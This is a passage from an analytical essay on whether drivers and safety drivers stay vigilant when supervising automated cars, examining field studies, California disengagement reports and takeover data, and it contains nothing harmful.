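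The studies also gave people different instructions. The Utah team encouraged participants to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, and chose people with long interstate commutes. The Volvo drivers were told only to drive as they would their own car, and they drove manually for more than three fifths of their time on highways. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, based on 47 vehicles, reports that on trips where drivers used partial automation, it was on about 32% of the time. That figure covers whole trips, not just interstates, but it suggests that a few weeks of encouraged use can give drivers as much practice as several months of ordinary ownership.

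System design also affects how readily drivers take their hands off the wheel. An early version of Tesla's Autopilot gave no visual warning until the driver's hands had been off the wheel for 60 seconds. In *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues analysed video of 12 people using this version on English roads for about 40 minutes each. Eleven triggered the warning at least once. These drivers did not need weeks of practice to start driving without their hands, although they had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping before, and a safety driver sat beside them.

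Banks's team interpret what they saw as complacency and over-trust. Hands off the wheel are weak evidence for that, since one of the drivers who ignored the warning appeared to be watching the road. Only two of the 12 drivers did anything unrelated to driving, and the researchers had been prompting all of them to switch between manual and automated control for another experiment. Confusion about whether Autopilot was on was a more convincing problem, and it happened five times. One driver was testing whether the car would take an exit by itself and kept their hands near the wheel, ready to step in. The driver was alert but didn't notice that a slight touch had switched Autopilot off, leaving nobody steering. When the car didn't take the exit, the driver took the wheel and said, "don't worry, I had a handle on it".

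Drivers may also pick up habits that come from the car's design and have little to do with trust. Some systems switch off when the driver steers, while others let the driver steer along with them. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), drivers who are used to the first kind are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations. They may have learned that touching the wheel turns off a feature they like. Volvo's updates let drivers steer more without switching Pilot Assist off. This might be why the nine drivers with the latest software took their hands off for about 4 seconds at a time in the last two weeks, compared with 11 seconds for the original ten.

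People seem to relax during their first weeks with one of these cars. They also relax when driving it by hand, and the Utah results suggest that this could account for much of the change. The Volvo and Tesla results suggest that automation makes some drivers relax further, but the studies are too small to show how many.

### Is it complacency?

Whether a decline in monitoring counts as complacency depends on how often the car fails and what happens when it does. If the car rarely makes mistakes, watching it a bit less is not obviously wrong, just as we don't call people complacent when they stop double-checking a calculator after a while.

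The field studies recorded phone use, eating and whether drivers' hands were on the wheel, but none estimated how often each car would have crashed if nobody had intervened. Reagan and colleagues may well be right that their results make a stronger case for monitoring drivers, but the results would look the same if every driver had judged the car's reliability perfectly.

There is some evidence that drivers adjust sensibly. In both the Utah and Washington studies, they used the automation less in conditions where it was likely to have trouble. The Washington drivers came to trust the automated speed control more, and their comments suggested that they had learned to use it within its limits. One driver in Banks's study perhaps overreacted to a single mistake. After a stationary car in a turning lane triggered a false collision warning, the driver took over and did not use Autopilot again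 for the rest of the drive.

But most of this concerns when people switch the automation on, not how closely they watch it afterwards. It also concerns weaknesses that appear often. Rau and colleagues say that all five of their models needed frequent intervention, so drivers had many chances to learn about faded lane markings. They had few or no chances to learn how the car would respond to an overturned lorry.

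A month of driving is far too short to show how reliable the system is. The 14 Tesla users in the IIHS study averaged about 860 miles each with Autopilot. Driving that far without a fault would still be compatible with a serious failure every 290 miles or so, which is about 40 a year for someone who drives 12,000 miles. A driver who starts using a phone after a month because the car "never makes mistakes" doesn't have enough evidence for that belief, even if the car later turns out to be excellent.

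A driver could be right to relax about the car's steering on a straight road but wrong to relax about obstacles. A driver who looks at a phone stops checking for both. Drivers can act on what they know about the steering by taking a hand off the wheel, which adds little risk if they are still looking ahead. This is a reason to treat hands off the wheel separately from eyes off the road, although the 2021 Volvo study counted both as signs of inattention.

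Even a driver who knew the exact failure rate might reasonably choose to monitor less than is safe for others. The driver gets all of the benefit of answering a message, while pedestrians and people in other cars bear part of the risk.

Crash statistics do not show whether drivers become less attentive. IIHS finds little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The automation might make driving safer while drivers offset the benefit by paying less attention, or drivers might be as attentive as ever and the automation might not help much. The Washington study also found no relationship between automation and crashes or near-crashes, but it had only 71 such events, five of them minor crashes.

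A better test would give similar drivers one of two cars whose failure rates differ by a known amount, and record where the drivers look over several months. If drivers are calibrating their trust, those with the less reliable car should keep watching more closely, especially in places where it performs badly. If they are becoming complacent, monitoring should fall by about the same amount in both cars, because drivers relax as time passes without incident. The Volvo updates nearly provided such a comparison by accident, but the groups differed in too many other ways.

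Researchers could also stage the same harmless failure in the first week and in the third month, using separate groups so that nobody expects it. An unchanged miss rate would suggest that experienced drivers had only given up checks they did not need. If the miss rate rose, the researchers would still have to weigh it against the car's actual failure rate. They could also record what drivers did after the staged failure. A driver who had misjudged the car should watch it more closely for some time. If a driver instead goes back to the phone within a few minutes, better information about the car will not fix the problem.

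## What do test fleets' disengagement records show about safety drivers?

Since 2014, California has required companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements. The records cover millions of miles of supervision by paid safety drivers, far more than any experiment. Two research teams used the early reports to study how fast safety drivers take control. Both concluded that drivers get slower as the cars get better, but the evidence for this is weak, and the reports were not designed to measure attention.

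### What companies had to report

Companies sent their reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) once a year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automation after a detected failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take manual control immediately. Companies had to report the type of road, the cause and who started the disengagement. They also had to report how many miles each car drove each month.

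This definition leaves out most takeovers. Waymo (2016) wrote that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons such as making the ride more comfortable, but it reported 124 disengagements for 2016. If "many thousands" means 5,000, it reported about 2.5% of the takeovers.

Companies do not have to report testing on private roads or in other states, or anything below Level 3, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The records therefore do not cover the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, or owners of cars with partial automation.

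In the early years, companies also had to report a "reaction time", the time between the car alerting the test driver to a technology failure and the driver taking manual control. A driver who notices a problem unaided has no alert to react to, so Waymo's list for 2016 gives no reaction time for takeovers the driver started. By September 2024, the rule no longer required reaction times.

### Less than a second

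Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the first reports, which covered 460,097 miles between September 2014 and November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave reaction times precise enough to use, as other companies gave upper limits such as "less than one second". Reaction times averaged 0.83 seconds across 165 alerts at Google and 0.84 seconds across 487 at Mercedes-Benz. An older study had found almost the same reaction time for braking in ordinary test vehicles, 0.82 seconds, but people in that study took about 0.27 seconds longer in cars they owned.

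*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) added the next year's reports. The data cover 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Averages over the whole dataset don't describe any actual fleet, because Waymo drove 95% of the miles but had 9% of the disengagements, while Bosch and Mercedes-Benz together had 64% of the disengagements in 0.4% of the miles.

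Banerjee's team found an average reaction time of 0.85 seconds. They compared it with 1.09 seconds for an ordinary driver (the older study's 0.82 plus the extra 0.27) and concluded that people who supervise automated cars need to be as alert as people who drive. That may well be true, but the drivers' average reaction time doesn't show how fast they needed to respond.

The reaction-time measurements are also rough. Where a company gave only a range, Banerjee's team used its upper end. Volkswagen reported one reaction time of nearly four hours, which the team suspected was a mistake. They must have left it out of the average, because even spread over all 5,328 disengagements it would have added more than two and a half seconds. Waymo's drivers sometimes took control 0.1 seconds after the alert, which is too fast to be a response to it, so they were probably already taking over.

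Banerjee and colleagues note that reaction time excludes the time it takes to detect the problem, and that both must fit into the time available. In one of their examples, a Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian at an intersection but did not stop, so the test driver took over as a precaution. With a car ahead and another changing lanes behind, the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the prototype. The driver was paying attention and took over without an alert, but still had too little time to avoid a crash.

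An average response time below one second is good evidence that these safety drivers were awake and close to the controls, but much weaker evidence that they were watching the road, because they were responding to an alert.

### Do drivers slow down as the miles add up?

Both teams found that drivers' reaction times rose with the number of autonomous miles a company had driven. Dixit and colleagues report correlations of 0.16 for Google and 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz. With the extra year of data, Banerjee and colleagues report 0.19 and 0.11. All four correlations are statistically significant. Dixit's team attribute the increase to drivers' growing trust in the cars. Banerjee's team note that disengagements per mile were falling over the same period, and infer that drivers become less alert as the system improves.

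The effect is small. A correlation of 0.16 means that miles driven account for about 2.6% of the variation in reaction times, and 0.12 means about 1.5%. Google's reaction times had a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds, so an increase of one standard deviation in the company's mileage was associated with reactions about 0.09 seconds slower. For Mercedes-Benz the difference was about 0.11 seconds. A car travelling at 25 mph covers three or four feet in that time.

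Trust is also only one possible explanation. Mileage is counted by company rather than by driver, so someone in their first week at Google in November 2015 would be treated as having over 400,000 miles of experience. If drivers with slower reactions joined later, or worked more shifts towards the end, the average reaction time would rise even if no individual driver's reactions slowed. This is more likely when there are only a few drivers. According to Banerjee and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz had two test cars in the first reporting period, so its 487 alerts may have come from a handful of people. The alerts are not independent observations, so the significance tests probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

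The cars and routes also changed. If engineers fixed the most urgent faults first, later alerts may have left drivers more time to check the mirrors before taking the wheel. Drivers took an average of 1.00 seconds to respond on highways and 0.83 on streets. With only 13 highway alerts, this difference was not significant, but a gradual shift in where a company tests could produce a trend as small as the one in question. Drivers may also respond more slowly to rare alerts because they are surprised, even if they don't trust the car at all.

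Comparing the two companies is more informative. In the first reporting period, Google's cars alerted their drivers to a failure about once every 1,560 miles, while Mercedes-Benz's did so about once every 3.6 miles, more than 400 times as often. The drivers' average response times differed by only 0.01 seconds, although Google's drivers should have been much slower if rare alerts slow responses. With this many measurements, a real difference of more than about 0.12 seconds would probably have shown up. However, the companies differed in other ways, and Google's rigorous training may have hidden some of the effect of rare alerts.

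The 2016 records allow a similar comparison within one company. Waymo's alerts became about nine times rarer, and its drivers' average reaction time was 0.90 seconds, 0.07 seconds longer than Google's average in the first period. Waymo had fewer than 50 such alerts that year, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

None of this contradicts the experiments on rare hazards, in which people had to find the hazard themselves.

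### Does an unreliable car make drivers readier to step in?

Dixit's team also found that in months when the automation disengaged more often per mile, drivers took over by hand more often too, with a correlation of 0.73. The correlation rose to 0.82 when the researchers used cumulative totals up to each month. They argue that drivers who have often seen the car fail trust it less and so step in sooner, which would be at least one benefit of unreliable automation.

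But bad software or difficult streets would produce the same correlation, because they give both the system and the driver more reasons to disengage. The figures also come from only two companies. Mercedes-Benz's drivers took over manually roughly every three miles, while Google reported one manual takeover every 6,150 miles. If the researchers pooled the two companies, as they appear to have done, the correlation could be high even if there was none within either company. Using cumulative totals makes this problem worse, since each month's figure includes all the earlier months.

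Google's count of disengagements is a poor measure of how readily its safety drivers took over. Drivers intervened whenever they had any doubt, but the company reported only the takeovers it later judged necessary for safety. Needless takeovers by a driver who had lost trust in the car would therefore not have raised the count.

The next year's figures don't fit the trust explanation very well either. Between the first report and the second, the rate at which Waymo's system detected a failure and handed over control fell by 89%, from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles. The rate of reported driver takeovers fell by only 19%, from 0.16 to 0.13. If drivers stepped in mainly because of system disengagements, takeovers would probably have fallen more.

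These figures also show a fall in the share of disengagements started by the system. According to Automotive Fleet, Google's first report listed 272 disengagements that followed a detected failure and 69 that followed a driver's own judgment, so the system started 80% of them. In 2016 it started only about a third. Waymo's engineers had removed most of the failures that came with an alert, so drivers had to notice a larger share of the remaining ones themselves.

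Banerjee and colleagues attribute about half of the disengagements at Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Waymo to the system, compared with 98% at Tesla and 100% at Volkswagen. Waymo's own figures for the two periods come to about two thirds, and it isn't clear why they differ from the paper's. Bosch and GM Cruise classified all of their disengagements as planned tests. It seems likely that Volkswagen did not report takeovers initiated by its drivers, because its figure would otherwise mean that there were none in almost 15,000 miles, during which the system disengaged 260 times. According to The Robot Report, the DMV first published who had initiated each disengagement with the reports for 2020, which should make later comparisons easier, although companies still supplied the data themselves.

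### Replaying the takeover

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done, so Waymo estimates it with a simulator. After each driver-initiated takeover, the car's system saves the circumstances leading up to it. The simulator then replays the scene with the automation still in control and predicts how the car and everyone around it would have behaved. It can also create thousands of variations, in which the car and other road users move at slightly different times, speeds and angles. Engineers use the results, along with the driver's comments, to decide which takeovers mattered for safety.

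Dixit and colleagues describe Google's first report, which listed 69 driver-initiated disengagements. Of these, 13 would have ended in a collision. Google classed the other 56 as safety-critical for other reasons, such as the car failing to perceive a traffic light properly or to yield to a pedestrian.

In signal detection terms, this procedure separates hits from false alarms, which a raw count of takeovers cannot do. Some of the discarded takeovers are not really false alarms, since the driver may have wanted a smoother ride. The procedure could also tell safety drivers whether they needed to step in, feedback that supervisors usually lack.

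But a replay can be wrong about how people would have acted. For example, a simulated cyclist may swerve in time when a real one might not have. The company that writes the driving software also builds the simulator, so both could contain the same mistaken assumption. If both were built on the assumption that buses give way, the simulator would classify a takeover that prevented a crash with a bus as unnecessary, and the company might not report it.

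Replaying takeovers also can't reveal misses, where a driver should have taken over but didn't. Crash reports may include some misses, but most of those reports are not about supervision. Dixit's team lists twelve crashes up to February 2016. In seven of them, another vehicle hit the test car while it was standing still. In three others, the driver had taken over moments before the crash. The records don't show whether those drivers took over too late or made things worse by taking over.

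Combining the simulations with the crash reports gives a very rough limit on the miss rate. In the first reporting period, Google's drivers prevented 13 simulated collisions, and none of the company's real crashes was the test car's fault. If the drivers really caught 13 out of 13 dangerous failures, their miss rate *m* was, with 95% confidence, below the value at which

(1 − *m*)¹³ = 0.05

which is about 21%. Three months after the period ended, a Google car in autonomous mode caused a crash because it wrongly expected another vehicle to give way, so the miss rate was not zero over the longer run. Legal fault is an imperfect test as well. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the automation shared responsibility for some crashes that were legally the other driver's fault. After more than 400,000 miles, then, the records cannot tell us whether these safety drivers missed one dangerous failure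 in a hundred or one in five.

### Why a falling rate is ambiguous

Companies and journalists have mostly used the reports to track how often cars disengage. Waymo's rate has fallen considerably. The figures below come from Waymo's 2016 report, Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, and the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which cites DMV data for 2025.

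| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 1,244 | 804 |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 195 |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 179 |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 91 |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 76 |
| 2025 | 19,200 | 52 |

The obvious explanation is that the cars improved, and they surely did. But a driver-initiated disengagement requires both a failure and a supervisor who notices it. If needless takeovers are left out, the rate of these disengagements is

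*D* = *f* × (1 − *m*)

where *f* is the failure rate and *m* the miss rate. *D* falls when the car fails less often, and it also falls when the supervisor misses more. With invented failure rates and miss rates, here are three ways in which disengagements could have dropped from 196 to 76 per million miles.

| Situation | Failures per million miles | Miss rate | Disengagements | Uncorrected failures |
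|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 200 | 2% | 196 | 4 |
| Better car, same supervisor | 78 | 2% | 76 | 2 |
| Better car, worse supervisor | 100 | 24% | 76 | 24 |
| Same car, much worse supervisor | 200 | 62% | 76 | 124 |

The public is safer than before in the second row. The risk in the third row is six times higher, even though the car fails half as often and the company's report looks just as good.

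Crash records can rule out the most extreme cases. If one uncorrected failure in five led to a collision, about the share in Google's first simulations, the rate in the last row would produce 25 collisions per million miles, which a company could hardly overlook. The rate in the third row would produce about five. At that rate, a fleet that drove a few hundred thousand miles a year might have only one or two such collisions annually, which would be hard to distinguish from the crashes that other drivers cause.

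Most of the largest drop in Waymo's rate, from 804 to 195, came from disengagements that the system started. These depend on the thresholds engineers set for handing over control, not on the driver's trust in the car, so growing trust is not a good explanation for the drop. Waymo said its thresholds were conservative, and relaxing them would reduce disengagements without improving the car. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the later drops came from a better car or a less watchful driver.

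Drivers can also trust the car more without becoming less attentive. A safety driver who has watched it yield correctly to hundreds of pedestrians may stop holding a foot over the brake each time. That reduces needless takeovers, and it does no harm if the driver still notices when the car fails to slow for a pedestrian. A company that reports every precautionary takeover would then show a falling rate even though the car had not improved and its drivers were supervising it as well as before.

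A rising rate is just as hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog reports that Nuro, which makes automated driving systems, went from one disengagement every 2,044 miles in 2024 to one every 646 miles in 2025, and treats this as a sign that the technology is unproven. That may be right, but the rate would also rise if Nuro had moved to harder streets or told its drivers to step in earlier. Stepping in earlier would probably have made the testing safer. A company could also improve its published number by encouraging drivers to wait longer, which is a good reason not to judge companies by it.

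Disengagement rates are also a poor basis for comparing companies. In 2025, according to the same group, Waymo had 174 disengagements in 3,346,709 miles and Zoox, a robotaxi company, had 20 in 1,213,646. Zoox's rate was about a third of Waymo's, but the difference is not a direct measure of how reliable the cars were or how much the drivers trusted them. The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

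The mix of testing also changes from year to year. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2023. The next year they drove 4,498,066 miles, 3,945,171 of them with a safety driver, according to SCVNews. In the year to November 2025, the latest with an annual total, they again drove more than 9 million. A statewide rate could therefore rise or fall only because one large company expanded or stopped testing.

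### What companies have to report under the 2026 rules

California is replacing these reports under new rules for automated vehicles, which the DMV announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped disengagement reporting because the data did not provide meaningful safety insights. It describes the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine one. The text of the old rule was narrower, and Waymo's 2016 report quotes an earlier DMV explanation that the definition was meant to exclude routine disengagements. Because the DMV itself has described the rule inconsistently, companies probably applied it in several different ways.

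Under the California DMV's new regulations, companies must file monthly reports of every time a test driver takes over in response to a system failure that affects the driving, including failures that a simulation predicts would have been harmless. The monthly reports begin 120 days after the regulations take effect. Other reports cover collisions, miles driven, hard braking by the automation, and driverless cars that get stuck.

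The new data should give a better count of technical faults but may reveal less about safety drivers. The DMV describes a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automation from driving reliably. A car whose sensors and computers all work may still misjudge a cyclist, and it is unclear whether companies have to report the takeover that follows. If they don't, the data will omit many of the cases where the outcome depends most on the driver's vigilance. Companies must report the time, place and cause of each incident, but not whether the car gave an alert or how long the driver took to respond.

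The DMV can, however, demand sensor data and camera footage from up to 30 seconds before a reported failure. An investigator could use these to establish when a hazard first became visible and how long the driver took to act, whether or not the system gave an alert. That delay would measure vigilance far better than the old reaction times, but the regulations do not require companies to calculate it.

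## When and why do car owners take back control?

Owners of partially automated cars file no disengagement reports, so researchers have had to study their takeovers with cameras and interviews. The best-known camera study is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, released in 2019 by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It covers thousands of takeovers in difficult situations and classes none of them as late, which seemed to show that owners are excellent supervisors.

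### No late takeovers in 8,729 situations

Fridman's team used cameras in 21 Teslas to film the driver, the cabin and the road ahead. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them (about 112,500) with Autopilot on. The researchers reviewed 18,928 disengagements, roughly one for every six Autopilot miles, and looked for "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. MobileSyrup's *MIT study determines Tesla drivers remain vigilant when using Autopilot* (2019) gives curves and other cars as examples. Several people judged each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. According to Business Insider, a response was late if it took more than one second.

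The researchers found 8,729 tricky situations and no late responses. In *MIT Study*, the Slashdot user Rei breaks down 8,682 of them. In 90.6%, the driver anticipated the problem and took over before it arose. In 4.5%, the driver reacted quickly to something already happening, and the remaining 4.9% were "other". The 47 situations missing from this breakdown are probably the ones that MobileSyrup attributes to the car rather than the driver.

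The researchers measured what they called "functional vigilance". Edward Niedermeyer quotes their definition in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. The term covers a driver's ability to detect critical signals and to choose when to supervise and when to drive by hand. Mackworth's observers had no such choice because they had to watch the clock until the session ended. An owner who switches Autopilot off before a junction where it did badly last week shows functional vigilance without having to detect a critical signal.

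That is sensible to measure, since avoiding a failure is at least as good as catching one. But it means the result contradicts the laboratory research less than it seems to. A person could be poor at spotting rare failures and still do well by this measure, as long as the failures happen in places they have learned to avoid.

One driver who claimed to have taken part described this kind of learning in the comments below Rei's summary. The driver turned Autopilot on wherever the lane was marked on both sides. They had learned that it handled hill crests poorly, and they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

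According to Business Insider, Fridman's team suggested that the results were good because drivers knew Autopilot was imperfect and used it in situations it was not designed for, which made them more attentive. Rei concludes that drivers may become less attentive as the system improves.

The first explanation is plausible and fits the experiments on rare hazards. The drivers dealt with a tricky situation about every 13 Autopilot miles, or every 13 minutes at 60 mph, often enough to remind them that the car needs help. But the result does not show that the imperfections kept drivers alert, because that would take a comparison with similar drivers whose cars needed less help. Tesla's software changed during the study, so comparing the same owners before and after a large improvement would be a first step.

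The second explanation is more awkward because trying the system in unsuitable places is dangerous, even if it may well teach most owners where it fails. Niedermeyer points out that crash investigators had found that the lack of hard limits on where Autopilot could operate contributed to a driver's death.

### Misses that could not appear

The study sampled only disengagements, so, like California's records, it leaves out the failures that drivers missed. If a Tesla drifted over a lane marking and back while its owner was reading a message, nobody annotated it. According to Business Insider, the researchers acknowledged this limitation. To estimate how often drivers miss failures, they would have had to annotate random stretches of Autopilot driving, including those in which nobody took over.

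The finding that no takeovers were late also rests on fewer than 8,729 cases. In nine in ten of the situations, the driver acted before anything had gone wrong and so could hardly have been late. The quick reactions, of which there were about 390, are a better test. If they were independent, the true share of late reactions would be below 0.8%, with 95% confidence. They came from only 21 cars, so they were not really independent, but the result is still good, because drivers who were regularly absorbed in their phones would probably have produced a few late takeovers.

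Crashes would have revealed some of the misses, and Niedermeyer notes that the dataset contains no crashes. But it covers only 112,500 miles, and zero crashes over that distance is compatible with a rate as high as one every 37,500 miles. That is about six times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla estimates for the average American driver.

The drivers were also unusual. The researchers recruited owners through flyers, social networks, online forums and word of mouth. Niedermeyer argues that Tesla enthusiasts, some of whom own shares in the company, would make a point of driving safely for the cameras. He also criticises the lack of peer review. He discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, and that this and other signs of what he sees as a pro-Tesla bias affected his view of the work. The self-described participant wrote that they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention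 perhaps 1% of the time. It does seem hard to drive differently for the cameras for months. Self-selection is a more serious worry, because people who sleep or watch films behind the wheel are unlikely to volunteer for a study that films them.

Finally, the technology in the cars was old even then. Rei writes that fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation Autopilot hardware, and that most of the miles were driven with older software.

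The evidence still supports a more modest conclusion, that partial automation does not make every owner stop supervising, at least while the car needs help every few miles. These owners used Autopilot for a third of their driving, had learned many of its weaknesses, and were prompt when they did take over. The number of failures they missed is unknown.

### Looking away for longer

Studies of where drivers look are less reassuring, although some draw on the same MIT project. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched off Autopilot on a highway with no emergency. According to the summary of that study in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022), glances away from the road tended to be longer with Autopilot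 than in manual driving, especially glances down or towards the centre of the dashboard. The average glance lasted 0.3 seconds longer, and the proportion lasting more than two seconds was 425% higher.

Ebel's team found a smaller difference in Mercedes-Benz test vehicles that employees also used for leisure trips. They examined 10,139 episodes in which a driver used the touchscreen while driving. When the car controlled both steering and speed, the average glance at the screen was 20% longer than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high.

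This change does not seem to need a long drive. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* reports on 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, glances down and towards the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes minutes to develop, so it cannot explain this. Trust is a better explanation, but the cause could also run the other way, with some drivers switching Autopilot on because they want to look at their phone. (Habits also shift over weeks, as the month-long study of new Autopilot users found.)

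Owners could look away for longer and still take over promptly. Someone who looks down for three seconds on an empty straight, then looks up well before the next junction, would do badly on Morando's measure of glances but well on Fridman's measure of takeovers. A long glance is dangerous only if the car fails during it. In Fridman's data, drivers had to react quickly about once every 290 Autopilot miles. Suppose they spent 1% of the time (an invented figure) in glances too long to allow a response, and that failures were no less likely at those moments. Failures would then have occurred during such glances about four times in the whole study. If the car recovered each time before the driver noticed, the study would have had no takeover to annotate.

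### When the car lets go

Nearly all of the tricky situations in Fridman's study ended with the driver choosing to take over. When the system disengages on its own, the driver does not choose the timing. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) studied these disengagements in Super Cruise, Cadillac's partial automation for mapped highways. Super Cruise allows drivers to take both hands off the wheel while a camera tracks their head position. Fourteen people each borrowed a Cadillac for a month. In 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on, the system required 265 immediate takeovers, an average of one every 21 miles. Some drivers had none, and one had 52.

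The researchers coded the video frame by frame for the 187 events in which they could see the driver's eyes and hands and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In the five seconds before a disengagement, drivers directed 83% of their glances at the road and 8% at the instrument cluster behind the wheel. In the five seconds afterwards, they directed 68% at the road and 27% at the cluster. Long glances at the road also got much shorter. The longest 15% lasted more than about 6.6 seconds before the disengagement and more than 1.8 seconds afterwards.

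Drivers looked at the dashboard just as they had to start steering. Gershon's team think they were probably looking for the reason for the disengagement, or checking what the system was still doing. In 89% of the cases, the car kept controlling its own speed, so drivers had to find out whether they needed to take over the steering or the speed.

Cadillac drivers with both hands off the wheel took an average of 2.4 seconds to resume steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with at least one hand on it. At 65 mph, a car travels about 57 feet in those extra 0.6 seconds. Google's safety drivers averaged 0.83 seconds in the early California reports, but they were trained professionals. The Cadillac drivers also may not have hurried if the road was straight and the car was still keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead.

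### Taking over to avoid finding out

More than half of the disengagements in Fridman's study did not involve a tricky situation. Some presumably happened because the driver wanted to leave the highway or change lanes. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which covers 98 trips by two drivers, links Autopilot disengagements to changes in steering and speed that could be quite small.

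Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews help explain why drivers took over in anticipation of a problem. Most of their interviewees had both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, Tesla's more ambitious system for city streets. One described a left turn through a gap in oncoming traffic. The car might have accelerated hard enough, but the driver was "just not willing to find out" and risk a crash. Another took over in a turn, and his passenger then told him that the car would have made it. Nordhoff and De Winter accept that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary.

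Several people took over because the car drove differently from how they would have, for example by reacting later or stopping for no obvious reason. Comparing the car's driving with their own is a crude way to detect failures, but it probably works as long as bad driving feels wrong to the driver. It would work less well with smoother software, because a car that smoothly approaches a red light it has not detected feels the same as one that is about to brake.

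Some interviewees also switched FSD Beta off when they were tired, because supervising it took more concentration than driving. If others do the same, owners mostly supervise the system when they are fresh, which would make them look more vigilant. Tired owners would have less reason to turn off a system that was less stressful to supervise.

Owners also reacted to particular failures. One car braked from 80 mph to about 40 on a clear interstate, and its driver stopped using the system for about a month. Some owners tested each software update on the same stretch of road, and if it did badly, they stopped using the system until the next one. Others drove by hand in unfamiliar cities. These precautions are sensible, but they only protect against weaknesses the owner has noticed or suspects.

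The interviews cannot show which reasons are most common, because Nordhoff and De Winter did not count takeovers. They also recruited through social media and online forums for Tesla users. Of the 103 interviewees, 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

### Failures that owners filmed

Fridman's sample leaves out failures that nobody corrected. Videos that owners upload have the opposite bias, because people rarely post an uneventful drive. For *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025) collected 277 such clips from five platforms, including YouTube and Douyin. Each shows one "micro accident", such as a swerve, a wrong turn or sudden braking, filmed from the driver's point of view.

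Risky lane changes and wrong turns made up 43% of the clips, and traffic violations another 7%. In both groups, the software generally neither warned the driver nor corrected itself. It usually did give a warning when the car was unsteady in its lane. These percentages are shares of uploaded clips, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs on the road.

Xiang's team paid people recruited online half a dollar each to watch one clip. For some of them, the team cut the clip 0.4 seconds before the event and asked what might happen. Only 61 of 189 responses predicted an emergency. The paper's highlights report this as two thirds of drivers failing to recognise risky situations beforehand, but the figure describes the online viewers, and the researchers could not see the drivers' faces.

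This does not contradict the 90% of tricky situations that drivers anticipated in Fridman's study, because the two figures measure different things. Fridman's 90% is a share of the situations in which drivers took over, and those drivers knew their cars and often the road. Xiang's participants saw half a minute of a stranger's drive, and every clip led to an event, so the researchers could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Xiang's result still suggests that many failures give little visible warning to someone who has not seen the car fail there before.

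The car's display may have helped a little. When the screen showed that the car was misreading the lane markings, participants rated the chance of an emergency at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.9 when it showed nothing unusual. A driver who notices such a sign can take over early, although checking the screen means looking away from the road.

### When takeovers become rare

Soon after the MIT study came out, Fridman discussed it with Tesla's chief executive in the *Elon Musk* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Musk thought driver vigilance would soon stop mattering because, within a year or so, human intervention would make the car less safe. He compared the supervising driver to an elevator operator. Seven years later, Tesla still sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

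The intervention rates above describe much older cars. The Cadillac figures, for example, date from 2018 and 2019. Some of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees could not drive ten minutes, or even a mile, on FSD Beta without stepping in. These findings don't show how often drivers need to intervene in cars on sale today.

Manufacturers are in the best position to know when and why owners take back control. In the same podcast, Musk said that a takeover sends a trigger to Tesla, which tries to work out whether the driver acted for convenience or because Autopilot was not working properly. Outsiders would have to rely on what the company publishes or on owners who report their own drives, and those owners are likely to be enthusiasts.

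Either kind of count would be as ambiguous as California's disengagement rates, because it can fall when drivers trust the car more or avoid difficult streets. It also falls when owners stop using a bad update, because the worst software then accumulates the fewest miles.

If a supervised car completes long trips without a takeover, its owner has fewer chances to learn where it fails. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year and uses Autopilot as much as Fridman's participants did would encounter about 320 tricky situations a year at their rate. With a car that was a hundred times better, there would be about three, too few to learn that the car has trouble with, say, the crests of hills. The owner would have to rely more on detecting failures and less on avoiding them, and the MIT study tested detection less than any other part of functional vigilance.

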